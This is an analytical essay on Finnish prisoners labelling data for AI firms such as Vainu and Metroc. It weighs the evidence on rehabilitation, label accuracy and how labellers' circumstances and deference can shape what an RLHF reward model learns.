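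Vainu's founder, Tuomas Rasila, presented the work to Chen as a way to develop skills for the future, but also said the tasks had "zero learning curve". Chen pointed out that a task anyone literate can do at once is unlikely to teach them much. Outside experts were also doubtful. Roberts called such work rote, menial and repetitive, and said a university researcher who proposed a similar partnership with prisoners would not get it past an ethics board. Lilly Irani thought excitement about AI was making an old form of exploitation look like prison reform.

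Rasila and the prison staff were thinking of different people. A graduate would learn nothing from deciding whether an article is about Apple or apples, but a prisoner who left school early and avoids reading might get useful practice. Irani and Roberts commented on Vainu's project within months of its start, and neither had studied it. Their doubts apply more to the claim that labelling prepares people for jobs than to the claim that it gives them reading practice.

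The claim that the work helps prisoners find jobs is weak. Oğuz Alyanak of the Fairwork project, speaking of the industry in general, told Min that labelling companies often advertise the work as a way to gain skills for later employment. He thinks most people take it because they have few other opportunities. In Finland, Vainu and Metroc went to the prisons partly because paying Finns ordinary wages to label text costs too much, so a released prisoner is unlikely to find labelling work there at an ordinary wage.

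Prisoners in Finland can complete all or part of a vocational qualification through other prison work, in fields such as construction, metalwork and vehicle repair, according to the Prison and Probation Service of Finland. The teachers come from schools outside the prison, and the certificates do not show that the holder studied in prison. No published account mentions a certificate for labelling. Metroc's introduction to the building industry might help someone applying to a construction firm, but a welding qualification would surely help more.

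The digital skills are narrower than the term suggests. Järveläinen and Rantanen asked 12 women in Finland's first Smart Prison what they would need to do online after release. The women talked about banking, finding a flat, and applying for benefits, jobs and courses. Oona, aged 27, thought that someone who could already do these things was less likely to return to crime, saying "You won't commit crimes for money".

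Labelling involves none of this, because prisoners can use the computers only for the company's tasks. Labelling may make someone who has never touched a computer less afraid of one, as it did for the woman officials liked to mention, but that person would still have to learn how to log in to a bank. The Smart Prison's devices come closer to what the women wanted, though the women still depended on staff to log in to most outside services. Money has since become a problem too. Järveläinen and Rantanen report that all three Smart Prisons have cut the number of laptops in cells and now make prisoners share them.

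### Does the work keep people out of prison?

The Prison and Probation Service of Finland says that work and studies reduce reoffending, but it cites no research. The claim is plausible, but the effect of prison work is hard to test because prisoners who sign up for work and stick with it are often those who were already more likely to find a job and stay out of trouble. If they reoffend less, the work may not be the cause.

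In the best-known attempt to get round this problem, Saylor and Gaes, two researchers at the US Federal Bureau of Prisons, followed federal prisoners for up to 12 years. They compared those who had worked in prison factories with similar prisoners who had not, and reported in 1997 that the factory workers were 24% less likely to return to prison. They matched the two groups on factors such as age and criminal record but could not match them on motivation, so the true effect may be smaller. The factories also offered regular jobs, which are quite different from three hours at a laptop.

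*Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment* (2020), a Norwegian study by Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, accounts for motivation much better. Norwegian courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges send more people to prison than others, so the researchers could compare similar defendants who did and did not go to prison. Prison cut the chance of reoffending within five years by nearly 30 percentage points, and the improvement came from people who had been out of work before. They also took part in more job training. This is encouraging for Finland, which runs its prisons in a similar way, but the study measured the effect of prison as a whole. It cannot show how much of that effect came from work, let alone from any particular kind of work.

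*(Doing) Time Is Money* (Pandeli and Longman, 2024) argues that work in a private British prison made prisoners more preoccupied with money and held back their rehabilitation. The paper draws on ten months that Pandeli spent in the prison's workshops and on 40 interviews with prisoners. The men did simple jobs for outside companies, such as packing books and repackaging car parts, in rooms of 35 prisoners with two instructors. The study did not measure reoffending, and the fieldwork dates from 2011 and 2012. Finnish labellers work in much smaller groups, for a public prison service with different aims, but their tasks are similarly repetitive, and Robin too did the work partly for the money.

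The strongest evidence on digital access is also British. McDougall, Pearson and colleagues (2017) studied 13 prisons that introduced self-service computers at different times. Prisoners used them for everyday tasks such as ordering meals. Reoffending in the first year after release fell by 5.36%, compared with 0.78% in similar prisons without the computers. The staggered start makes this more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison. The finding supports the Smart Prison more than labelling, because the computers let prisoners manage their own affairs.

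The women in the Smart Prison were less sure. Järveläinen and Rantanen asked them to respond to the statement that the prison's digitalisation makes it much easier to return to society and give up crime. In 15 interviews, including three repeats, the women disagreed seven times, had reservations six times and agreed twice. Those who disagreed said that computers did not affect whether someone gives up crime, or that the prison allowed too little access to make a difference. The women responded better to the idea that the prison was a place to learn skills for a life without crime, with seven responses in favour, seven with reservations and one against.

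A second article by Järveläinen and Rantanen, also not about labelling, draws on all 37 interviews with women and staff from the same fieldwork. It concludes that digital access can help prisoners return to society, especially when staff treat them humanely. It also finds that the women lacked skills and chances to use services independently. The interviews show what prisoners and staff think, but the researchers say that the effect on reoffending still needs study.

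Nobody appears to have published figures on employment or reoffending among prisoners who labelled data. Even if the prison service had kept track of them, there may be too few of them to show an effect. Only a few dozen prisoners worked for Vainu, or a little under 100 by the estimate Rasila gave Chen. Suppose researchers could trace 50 of them, and 45% of similar prisoners reoffend, the rate Järveläinen and Rantanen give for women in Finnish prisons. They would expect 22 or 23 of the 50 to reoffend. If labelling cut the rate by five percentage points, the expected number would fall to 20, and chance often produces a difference that large.

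Lehtiniemi seems to accept that the benefits are unproven. In his reply to Wired, he wrote that the project's overall effects "remain ambiguous" and described rehabilitation through computer work as a hope. The University of Helsinki's study of the Metroc project relies on observation and interviews. These methods could show whether prisoners value the work or read more confidently after a few months of it, but not whether they are more likely to find a job or stay out of prison.

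## Do a labeller's circumstances change how accurate the labels are?

Representatives of Vainu, the first company to buy labels from Finnish prisons, were pleasantly surprised by the quality of the prisoners' work. It was higher than they had come to expect from Mechanical Turk, according to Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein's chapter for Pink and colleagues. This seems to be the only published judgement of how accurate prisoners' labels are.

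The judgement deserves some weight, because Vainu was paying for the labels and its software checked them. But Vainu published no accuracy figures, and no outsider appears to have checked a sample. The company also had a reason to speak well of a project that had brought it publicity.

The comparison with Mechanical Turk is also loose. A fair test would give prisoners and other Finnish readers the same Finnish texts and instructions. Vainu could hardly have run that test on Mechanical Turk, where it had found too few Finnish readers. Its representatives were presumably comparing the prisoners' work with English labels, or with Finnish labels from people who struggled with the language.

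They may also have been used to poor work, in which case they would have been pleased with almost anyone who read the text. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked students and crowd workers whether the word "they" in Reddit comments meant several people, a type of person or one particular person. The task included a few questions to catch people who weren't paying attention, and Hartmann excluded 23 of the 41 crowd workers.

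Metroc has not published accuracy figures either. It kept its prison project going for well over a year longer than planned, so the labels were probably worth what it paid, but even fairly inaccurate labels could be worth buying if they were cheap enough. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments on other workers, mostly crowd workers. None of these experiments appears to have included prisoners, so applying their results to prisons is an inference.

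### Language and reading

The simplest explanation for Vainu's verdict is that the prisoners could read Finnish. Knowing the language makes it much easier to decide whether "Nokia" is a town or a company, whatever the labeller's pay or legal status.

Formal skill seems to matter less than one might expect. In Hartmann's study, local students got 80.8% of the pronouns right, while self-described experts among the crowd workers got 68.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to prefer self-described experts. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024), which reports a larger experiment on labelling photographs, found that labellers with a university degree were slightly more accurate. Clear instructions made about three times as much difference as a degree and about six times as much as labelling experience.

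These results don't show how accurately weak readers label. About 83% of the people in the photograph experiment had been to college or university, whereas Finnish officials said that many people in closed wards struggle with learning. A prisoner who reads slowly may well handle a short business story but lose track of a planning notice with three clauses and an appeal. The company could check this at little expense by giving each new labeller a few dozen gold questions, which have known answers, and comparing their accuracy on short and long texts.

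Labellers who are locked in are also at a disadvantage because they cannot look things up. One comment in Hartmann's study complains about "them" posting on social media without answering an email. A labeller who sees only that comment cannot tell whether "them" is a band, a company or one person, but an earlier comment in the same thread mentions "an artist". Hartmann's labellers could open the thread, but a prisoner on one of Vainu's laptops would have had to guess. The company can easily fix this by including the surrounding text or adding a button for "impossible to tell".

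### Clear instructions

Laux and his co-authors recruited 307 people through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for online studies. Each of them looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether each entrance was free of barriers for someone in a wheelchair. The researchers divided them at random into three groups with different instructions:

| Instructions | What they told the labeller | Labels that were right |
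|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | A wheelchair user must be able to get in without help | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, though a small doorstep is acceptable if technically necessary; ramps must be safe and easy to use | 76.8% |
| Full rules | No steps; a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable; ramps must also have a handrail | 85.6% |

Some labellers in each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were right. Those offered the bonus got 80.1% of labels right, compared with 78.2% for the others. The bonus therefore added about two percentage points, while full rules added almost 11 compared with the vague standard. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people with the full rules, who got 86.7% right with it.

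Part of the rules' advantage comes from how the experiment measured accuracy. One of the researchers made the answer key by labelling the photographs according to the full rules. A person with the vague instructions could sensibly accept a gentle ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong. Some of the 11 points therefore come from knowing what the researchers wanted, and only the rest from judging the photographs better. A company buying labels might not care about this distinction, because it wants labels that follow its own definitions.

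This is fairly good news for labelling by captive workers, because the company writes the instructions, and a clear rule should help a prisoner as much as a free worker who reads equally well. But the incomplete rules were hardly better than the vague standard. Vainu's rule that "the city of Helsinki" counts as an organisation when it hires people is precise enough to follow. Metroc's question about approved building permits would be like an incomplete rule if its guidelines didn't cover permits under appeal.

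Following the full rules also took longer, at 2.95 seconds a photograph compared with 2.56 under the vague standard. A crowd worker on piece rates loses money by taking this extra time and so has a reason to stop checking the rules after a while, whereas a prisoner on a daily allowance is paid the same however long each photograph takes.

### Pay and effort

Earlier experiments also suggest that higher pay does little to improve accuracy. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which people did more work when the pay was higher, but the work was no better. Workers who received more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than those who received less. The payment scheme did affect the quality of the work.

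Bonuses for good work have mixed results. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of the bonus alone had no effect on quality or effort. When workers did two similar tasks in a row, though, they did better on the second if the bonus had gone up and worse if it had gone down. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that bonuses improved the work on some tasks and not on others. Bonuses are most likely to help where extra effort visibly improves the work, as in proofreading, but they won't help someone understand a planning notice they can't follow.

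On this evidence, paying Finnish prisoners €4.62 a day probably doesn't make their labels much less accurate. If people judge their pay against what they are used to, prisoners have little reason to feel cheated by labelling in particular, because it pays about the same as packing screws.

However, the people in these experiments had chosen the task, and crowd workers can usually lose pay or their standing on the platform if they do it badly. Finnish prisoners have to take part in some activity, and they get the same allowance whether their answers are careful or careless. No experiment seems to have tested people in that position, so prisoners could make less effort than any group in these studies. But they also have less reason to rush, because prison activities in Finland have no quota, according to the chapter in Pink and colleagues.

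### Money worries

Pay can also affect accuracy because people who worry about money may find it hard to concentrate. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) hired 408 poor men in rural Odisha, India, to stitch leaves into disposable plates for two weeks. The men earned a fixed amount per plate. Four days before the end, some received what they had earned so far, while the rest received all their pay on the last day. The two groups therefore had the same reason to work hard but different amounts of cash in hand.

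The men who got their money early began paying off loans and buying household goods the same day. From the next day, they made 6.9% more plates than the others. They also seemed to concentrate better. Their plates had fewer signs of lapses, such as unnecessary leaves and holes where a man had pulled out a bad stitch. This evidence was fairly weak for the whole group but stronger for the poorest men. In a separate test, paying the men more per plate made them produce more but did not reduce their lapses.

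Stitching plates is very different from labelling text, but both require steady attention to a repetitive task. If the result also holds for labelling, the labellers most at risk of making errors are dependent workers who are free to leave but poor. The Venezuelan labeller Oskarina Fuentes never knew how much work she would have the next week, and the Syrian team in Lebanon had few other ways to earn a living. A Finnish prisoner, by contrast, is sure of a bed and a meal. Prisoners also worry about debts, appeals and children outside, and nobody has measured how this affects their labels.

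The experiment suggests that platforms and outsourcing firms could get better work inexpensively by paying workers sooner. The men in Odisha worked faster and more carefully, and the only extra money they received was the usual price for the additional plates.

### Tiredness and boredom

Labelling jobs can last for months, and quality may fall over that time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label in a project that lasted about ten weeks. Three undergraduates labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, corrected for chance with a version of kappa for more than two labellers, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the last.

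The students got faster, from about 20 seconds a tweet during training to under nine. Speed doesn't seem to have been the problem, since they were no more likely to disagree about tweets they had labelled quickly. But two of them started giving the same label many times in a row, which suggests they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Agreement fell most sharply around the time of tests and assignment deadlines.

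Timing had the strongest link with agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, kappa was 0.98, but it was 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The researchers think that people working at the same moment have similar energy and similar ideas about borderline cases. The students may also have been sitting together and talking, although the software hid their answers from one another. The gaps between their sessions grew longer in the later batches, so timing is hard to separate from fatigue. The study measured only agreement, so it cannot show which later labels were wrong.

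If long hours cause mistakes, Finnish prisoners should make fewer than most other captive or dependent labellers. Their sessions lasted three hours with a break. Lucy, the Chinese student on a compulsory placement, labelled for eight hours a day, and Sama's labellers in Nairobi worked nine-hour shifts. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) did an ethnographic study of two Indian labelling centres. At one of them, a team of nearly 100 people corrected the mistakes of automatic checkouts 24 hours a day. The client needed the most people from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., when American shops were busy.

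Short sessions don't protect against boredom that builds up over weeks. The prisoner who used the name Robin found the work dull and did it partly to pass the time. Someone who feels that way might start answering "no" without reading to the end. Metroc could check for this by looking for long runs of the same answer, since its software presumably stores the answers in order.

### Knowing what the labels are for

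One of Metroc's labellers was unsure what her answers were for. An experiment by Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner, published in 2013, gives some idea of whether this made her less accurate. They hired about 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk to mark objects in medical images. They told one group that the objects were tumour cells and that the labels would help medical researchers. They didn't tell the other two groups the purpose, but they told one of them that the researchers would throw the labels away.

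People who knew the images showed tumour cells were more likely to take the job and labelled more images, but their labels were not significantly better than those of people who knew nothing about the images. People who thought their work would be thrown away labelled as many images as those who knew nothing, but their labels were worse.

The unsure prisoner resembles the second group, so her labels were probably about as good as if she had known the work's purpose. A labeller who suspects that the work exists only to keep prisoners busy is a bigger risk, because she would belong in the third group. Her suspicion would be reasonable, since prisoners have long had to do pointless tasks. A company could address it by showing labellers a search result that their answers had improved. The main reason to tell labellers the purpose is still consent, because the gain in accuracy may be small.

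### Supervision and the chance to object

There is less experimental evidence on supervisors. Chandhiramowuli and her co-authors watched labellers at the two Indian centres for about 160 hours in 2022. Each team had a leader and senior labellers who checked the others' work, and many of the leaders and managers had started as labellers. The centres tracked hourly targets, the average time per task and "goodwill scores". The researchers argue that these numbers gave clients much control and left labellers little room for their own judgement. They did not measure accuracy, but an hourly target could harm it, because a labeller who stops to think about a difficult case falls behind.

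Labellers in Finnish prisons, by contrast, have no quota, so they have time to stop and think. But the prison officers and work supervisors in the room may know no more about building permits than the prisoners do. A team leader in India who has labelled thousands of similar images can usually say what the client wants, whereas a prison officer has to guess or ask Metroc.

Hartmann's study is an example of how a client can benefit from listening to labellers. The labellers had to explain their first ten answers and could comment on the others or mark themselves as unsure. Where they disagreed a lot, their comments revealed inconsistencies in Hartmann's own categories. Without the comments, these disagreements would have looked like careless work. The study did not test whether comments improve accuracy, because it had no comparison group without them.

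The Setswana project also had a comment field, but nobody used it, so providing one is not enough. Hartmann's requirement that labellers write a comment for the first ten items probably works better, because it teaches them that comments are normal.

No published account mentions a comment box in either Finnish project. Metroc's developers met the prisons' work supervisors once a month. If prisoners answered one question a minute at all 12 planned workstations for three hours each weekday, they would produce about 45,000 answers between meetings. If the guidelines didn't cover one in ten of those questions, about 4,500 answers could be wrong before anyone at the company heard about the problem. With a button for "this question doesn't fit", prisoners could report the problem the same day without any contact with the outside world that the prison might object to.

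A button would help less where complaining is risky, as it is for the Chinese students. The Syrian labellers already redo work without pay, and they might also fear that pointing out a gap will only create more unpaid work.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

Clients have worried since 2023 that crowd workers use chatbots to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they asked to summarise texts had used a chatbot. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at around 30% for a summarising task. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

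Summarising is an obvious task to give a chatbot, and workers use chatbots far less often across online tasks as a whole. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it for a study at least once, the heaviest-using 5% accounted for 64% of the cases.

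This is better evidence than the earlier estimates, because the researchers could see the conversations instead of guessing from the style of the answers. It still misses some cases, because three-quarters of the people who donated their histories also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not see those conversations. About half the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so the problem affects labelling too. Workers also risked little by using AI. Clients paid the usual money for all 60 submissions where the instructions clearly banned AI and the client had made a decision about payment.

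The low rate is compatible with how often researchers run into the problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom said they had used AI to fill in the survey. Of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed text from a chatbot. A researcher who collects thousands of answers needs to spot only one to be among the 44.

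Judging by the restrictions on their computers, Finnish prisoners almost certainly could not use a chatbot for this work, though nobody has published a check. This is an advantage for a client that insists on human answers, but a small one if crowd workers use chatbots for only about 1% of their tasks.

Having no access to a chatbot may even make a worker's labels less accurate. The best AI model in Hartmann's study got 94.5% of the pronouns right, while a majority vote of the human labellers got 86.2%. A worker who had secretly asked that model would have submitted better labels. The client would still have a reason to object, because five workers who ask the same chatbot will make the same mistakes, and the client would be paying five people for one opinion.

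### Why companies ask several people

The prison service said that putting the same question to several people would produce high-quality data for Vainu. The arithmetic supports this as long as people make their mistakes independently. Suppose three labellers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

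The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such labellers this rises to 94.2%, and with enough of them the majority is almost never wrong.

One careless person can undo this. If one of the three clicks at random, the two careful labellers are both right 64% of the time and settle the matter. They disagree 32% of the time, and the random click then decides, correctly in half the cases:

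0.64 + 0.32 / 2 = 0.80

The company has paid for three answers that together are no more accurate than one. Gold questions are a good defence here because someone who clicks at random will get about half of them wrong.

Voting helps much less when all the labellers make the same mistake. For example, they might all misread the same tenth of the questions, perhaps because the guidelines don't cover permits under appeal, even if each labeller is still right 80% of the time overall and their other mistakes are independent.

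| Labellers per question | Majority right, all mistakes independent | Majority right, one-tenth of questions misread by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 90% |

Adding more votes cannot raise accuracy above 90%, because every extra labeller also gets the misread questions wrong. Voting can even lower accuracy when a question is misleading enough. For example, if three people each have only a 40% chance of answering correctly, their majority is right 35% of the time.

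Real labellers' mistakes seem to overlap. Each person in Hartmann's study labelled 48 of the 174 comments, so a typical comment probably got about a dozen votes. If 11 labellers were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right at least 92% of the time. The majority in the study was right 86.2% of the time, which suggests that people mislabelled the same difficult comments, although they had no reason to consult one another.

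### Labellers who share a room

Prisoners have more opportunities than crowd workers to make the same mistakes as one another. Metroc's labellers all take the same introduction to the building industry. They have worked three to a room, and the women in Vainu's pilot sometimes asked one another how to solve a problem. If the most confident person in the room believes that "the city of Helsinki" always refers to a place, the others may soon believe it too.

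But conversation can also correct mistakes. Suppose three labellers are each right 80% of the time. If they work in silence and vote, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Now suppose they discuss every question, which raises their accuracy to 90% but makes them always give the same answer. Their majority is then right 90% of the time, practically the same as before. If discussion raised their accuracy any further, it would produce better labels than silent voting.

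However, the company loses information when labellers settle every question by discussion, because they all submit the same answers. If they worked separately, their disagreements would show which questions deserve a second look. Vainu could not have told whether everyone in a room had understood the rule or everyone had copied the same person. If its automatic audit relied mainly on agreement, both rooms would have scored equally well, which is another reason to be careful with its favourable verdict.

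None of this is unique to prisons. The Chinese students labelled with their whole class, and the Indian centres organised people into teams of about eight to ten. Crowd workers mostly work alone, which makes their mistakes more independent. But they also read the same instructions, so they will share any misunderstanding caused by a badly written rule.

A company can limit the damage by sending each question to labellers who have never met. Metroc planned workstations in four prisons, so it could send each notice to three of them. Labellers in the same prison could then help one another, and a misunderstanding in one prison would show up as a disagreement with the other two. A gap in Metroc's guidelines would still mislead labellers in all four prisons, so somebody who knows building permits also has to check a sample by hand.

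## Do a labeller's circumstances shape the values a model learns?

The tasks Finnish prisoners are known to have done were factual, so a labeller's opinion of builders or the town council shouldn't change the answer. No published account describes prisoners in any country supplying preference data by choosing between model outputs.

If prisoners had supplied preference data, outsiders would struggle to find out. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which tests training on panels of raters chosen to represent the public, notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed information about the raters. Companies' private datasets are even harder to inspect. The effect of captivity on a model's values therefore has to be inferred from evidence about other workers. Workers' circumstances could affect those values only if they changed the workers' choices,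 and if those changes persisted despite the client's instructions and the training.

### From choices to scores

A reward model usually learns to score outputs through the Bradley-Terry model. This is a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score, s, and makes the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

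P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training works backwards, looking for the scores that best fit the recorded choices. If people chose A in a share p of comparisons, the best-fitting difference is:

s_A − s_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do when the police want to search their flat. Answer A advises cooperating, and answer B explains how to refuse. Over many such pairs, a labeller truly prefers the A type 40% of the time. But half the time she reports what the client seems to want, which is A. The data then show A winning in 70% of cases:

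0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The labeller's real preferences would have given a score difference of ln(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.41, but her recorded choices give ln(0.7 / 0.3), or +0.85. The sign has changed, so training pushes the chatbot towards the answer she likes less.

If she were careless instead, and clicked at random half the time, A would win 45% of the time, and the difference would be smaller but in the same direction.

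| What the labeller does | A chosen | Learned score difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports her own preference | 40% | −0.41 |
| Clicks at random half the time | 45% | −0.20 |
| Reports the client's supposed wish half the time | 70% | +0.85 |

She doesn't have to defer half the time to reverse the result. In this example, anything more than one comparison in six is enough.

The usual checks would probably miss her deference. Two independent labellers with her true preferences would agree on 52% of pairs, while two who deferred as she does would agree on 58%. A company that judged its data by agreement would therefore rate the deferential labels as better.

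### Do people from different groups judge answers differently?

A labeller's circumstances do shape the values a model learns on some questions. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues showed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany a chatbot's answers to questions touching on gender. The chatbot had no safety filter, so some answers were unpleasant. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them more emotionally aware than liberals did.

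The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on the ratings of different groups. Copies trained on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than copies trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', or on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about five points.

The study is fairly direct evidence that a model can learn the outlook of the people who rated its answers. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but they may reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness more closely than another's, so the study can't show that one group's ratings make a better model.

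How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, while using the majority's rating reduced it by only 16. That 8-point gap is more than twice the one between men's and women's ratings. Agreement on toxicity within each group, corrected for chance, was also only 0.33 to 0.44, so a rater's group is a poor guide to how that person will rate a given answer.

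Other questions seem to divide groups much less. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) presented each of a series of everyday situations to ten people, who picked the better of two actions. People of different nationalities, age groups and sexes were about equally likely to pick actions that showed a given trait. Most of them lived in the United States or Britain, and similar averages can hide disagreement about particular situations, but the result gives reason to doubt that every judgement depends on background.

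Reward models represent some groups' opinions better than others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the models' scores on controversial topics with the opinions of different groups of the public. The models matched several groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes, and prompting them to favour a particular group's preferences was not enough to fix this. The labellers may not be the cause, since a reward model normally starts from a language model that already reflects opinions in its training text.

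None of these studies reports results for prisoners. People who have been arrested, tried and locked up would probably judge the two answers about a police search somewhat differently from other people. There is much less reason to expect a difference over which of two recipes is clearer.

### Labellers with no firm preference

The example of the police search assumes that the labeller has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that labellers often don't. They searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. The paired ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request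 for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and rated a reworded version at 0.

The researchers distinguish people who have no opinion from people who form one on the spot. Nobody has deep feelings about a greeting, so ratings of greetings contain no information about values. But someone who scores a neutral answer about a celebrity at 87 points one day and 54 another may have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive. That person has relevant values, and the rating depends on which of them comes to mind.

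This probably makes deference easier. A labeller with no opinion still has to choose an answer, so a hint about what the client likes, or a remark from someone at the next desk, could determine the choice. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test this, but they found that wording alone could change people's ratings.

The less consistent half of raters also rated material about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistency and permissiveness are really linked, conditions that make labellers inconsistent could also make a model more tolerant of harmful requests.

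Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't fix it by avoiding certain kinds of people. Nor do these results give any reason to expect prisoners to be worse than anyone else. The test covered only personal traits, so it doesn't show what effect months of dull work would have.

### Guessing what the client wants

Deference is well documented among dependent workers. Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at the company in Sofia that gives labelling work to refugees and migrants, and at another in Buenos Aires that employs young people from very poor neighbourhoods. In one project, the Sofia team outlined damage in photographs of cars for a Spanish client. Ali, who briefed the labellers and checked their work, said of the client's purpose, "I am not sure, because I don't ask about this."

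When the labellers' outlines differed, Ali called them into the office to work on the pictures together. The company's founder described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding". This makes sense for scratches on a car door, which the client needs everyone to outline in the same way. A team that worked this way would produce poor preference data, because it would remove the differences of opinion that the client was paying to learn about.

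Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied an Argentine company and three platforms that operate in Venezuela. They read 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 people, most of them labellers. Some instructions contained threats, such as "low quality responses will be banned and not paid". Managers at the Argentine company encouraged labellers to think about "what the client might want". In one project there, the client let the team choose its own names for vehicle types, provided the names were in neutral Spanish. The labellers and managers then spent a long time debating which words the client would consider neutral.

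Gonzalo, a labeller on one of the platforms, described a task on hateful posts. He said the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. Labellers who followed their own judgement would have their answers marked wrong. In another task, the client told labellers not to count an image as racist, although the researchers considered it plainly antisemitic.

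Miceli and Posada conclude that poverty and dependence leave these workers little choice but to obey. The interviews support this, but the study had no comparison group of labellers who could afford to lose the work. Most labellers at the Argentine company gave a less desperate reason for accepting the client's view. They said the client knows what it is building.

Labellers with better prospects seem to defer too. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 labellers at Indian companies, many of them engineering graduates hoping for a career in AI. Their work also followed the priorities of people above them, and their targets rose as soon as the labellers met them. An ordinary office hierarchy may therefore be enough to produce deference, and dependence may merely strengthen it.

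### When deference is what the company ordered

A labeller who reports the client's view distorts the data only if the client wanted the labeller's own. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that a labeller might have:

- **Extension:** the labeller applies the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to consider themselves.
- **Evidence:** the labeller helps the designers find out something they don't know, such as whether an answer is true or whether the public would find it offensive.
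- **Authority:** the labeller is part of a representative group that has some right to decide how the model should behave.

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, mostly used labellers in the first role. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences". They used a chat room to answer labellers' questions about difficult cases, and tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In such a project, a labeller who guesses what the client wants is doing the job properly. The model would learn the same values from a prisoner as from a professor if both followed the instructions perfectly.

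This is the best argument against worrying about the labeller's circumstances. It applies well to tasks with detailed rules, but less well where the rules don't settle the answer. Coyne points out that OpenAI also told labellers to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without explaining whether to judge this by company policy, public opinion or their own standards. One labeller might then defer while another gives a personal view, and the reward model would learn from a mixture of the two.

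In the same year, Anthropic gave crowd workers a role closer to the second. It mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and it did not filter them by agreement. Workers who deferred to the company would damage this kind of data, because the company would mistake its own opinions for independent evidence.

Coyne warns that developers may present a model as reflecting other people's judgement when they have kept control themselves. If a company had prisoners apply its rules and then advertised the result as human preferences, it would be attributing choices to people who had not made them, which would let it avoid some responsibility.

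Finnish prisoners would have little reason to please a client, whose opinion of the work doesn't affect their allowance. They might have more reason to please the staff, who supervise the labelling and whose colleagues decide on leave and moves to an open prison. That gives them no motive to misreport a building permit, but a prisoner choosing between the two answers about a police search, with an officer in the room, may well pick the one that advises cooperating. Nobody has tested this inference.

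### The dispute over "delve"

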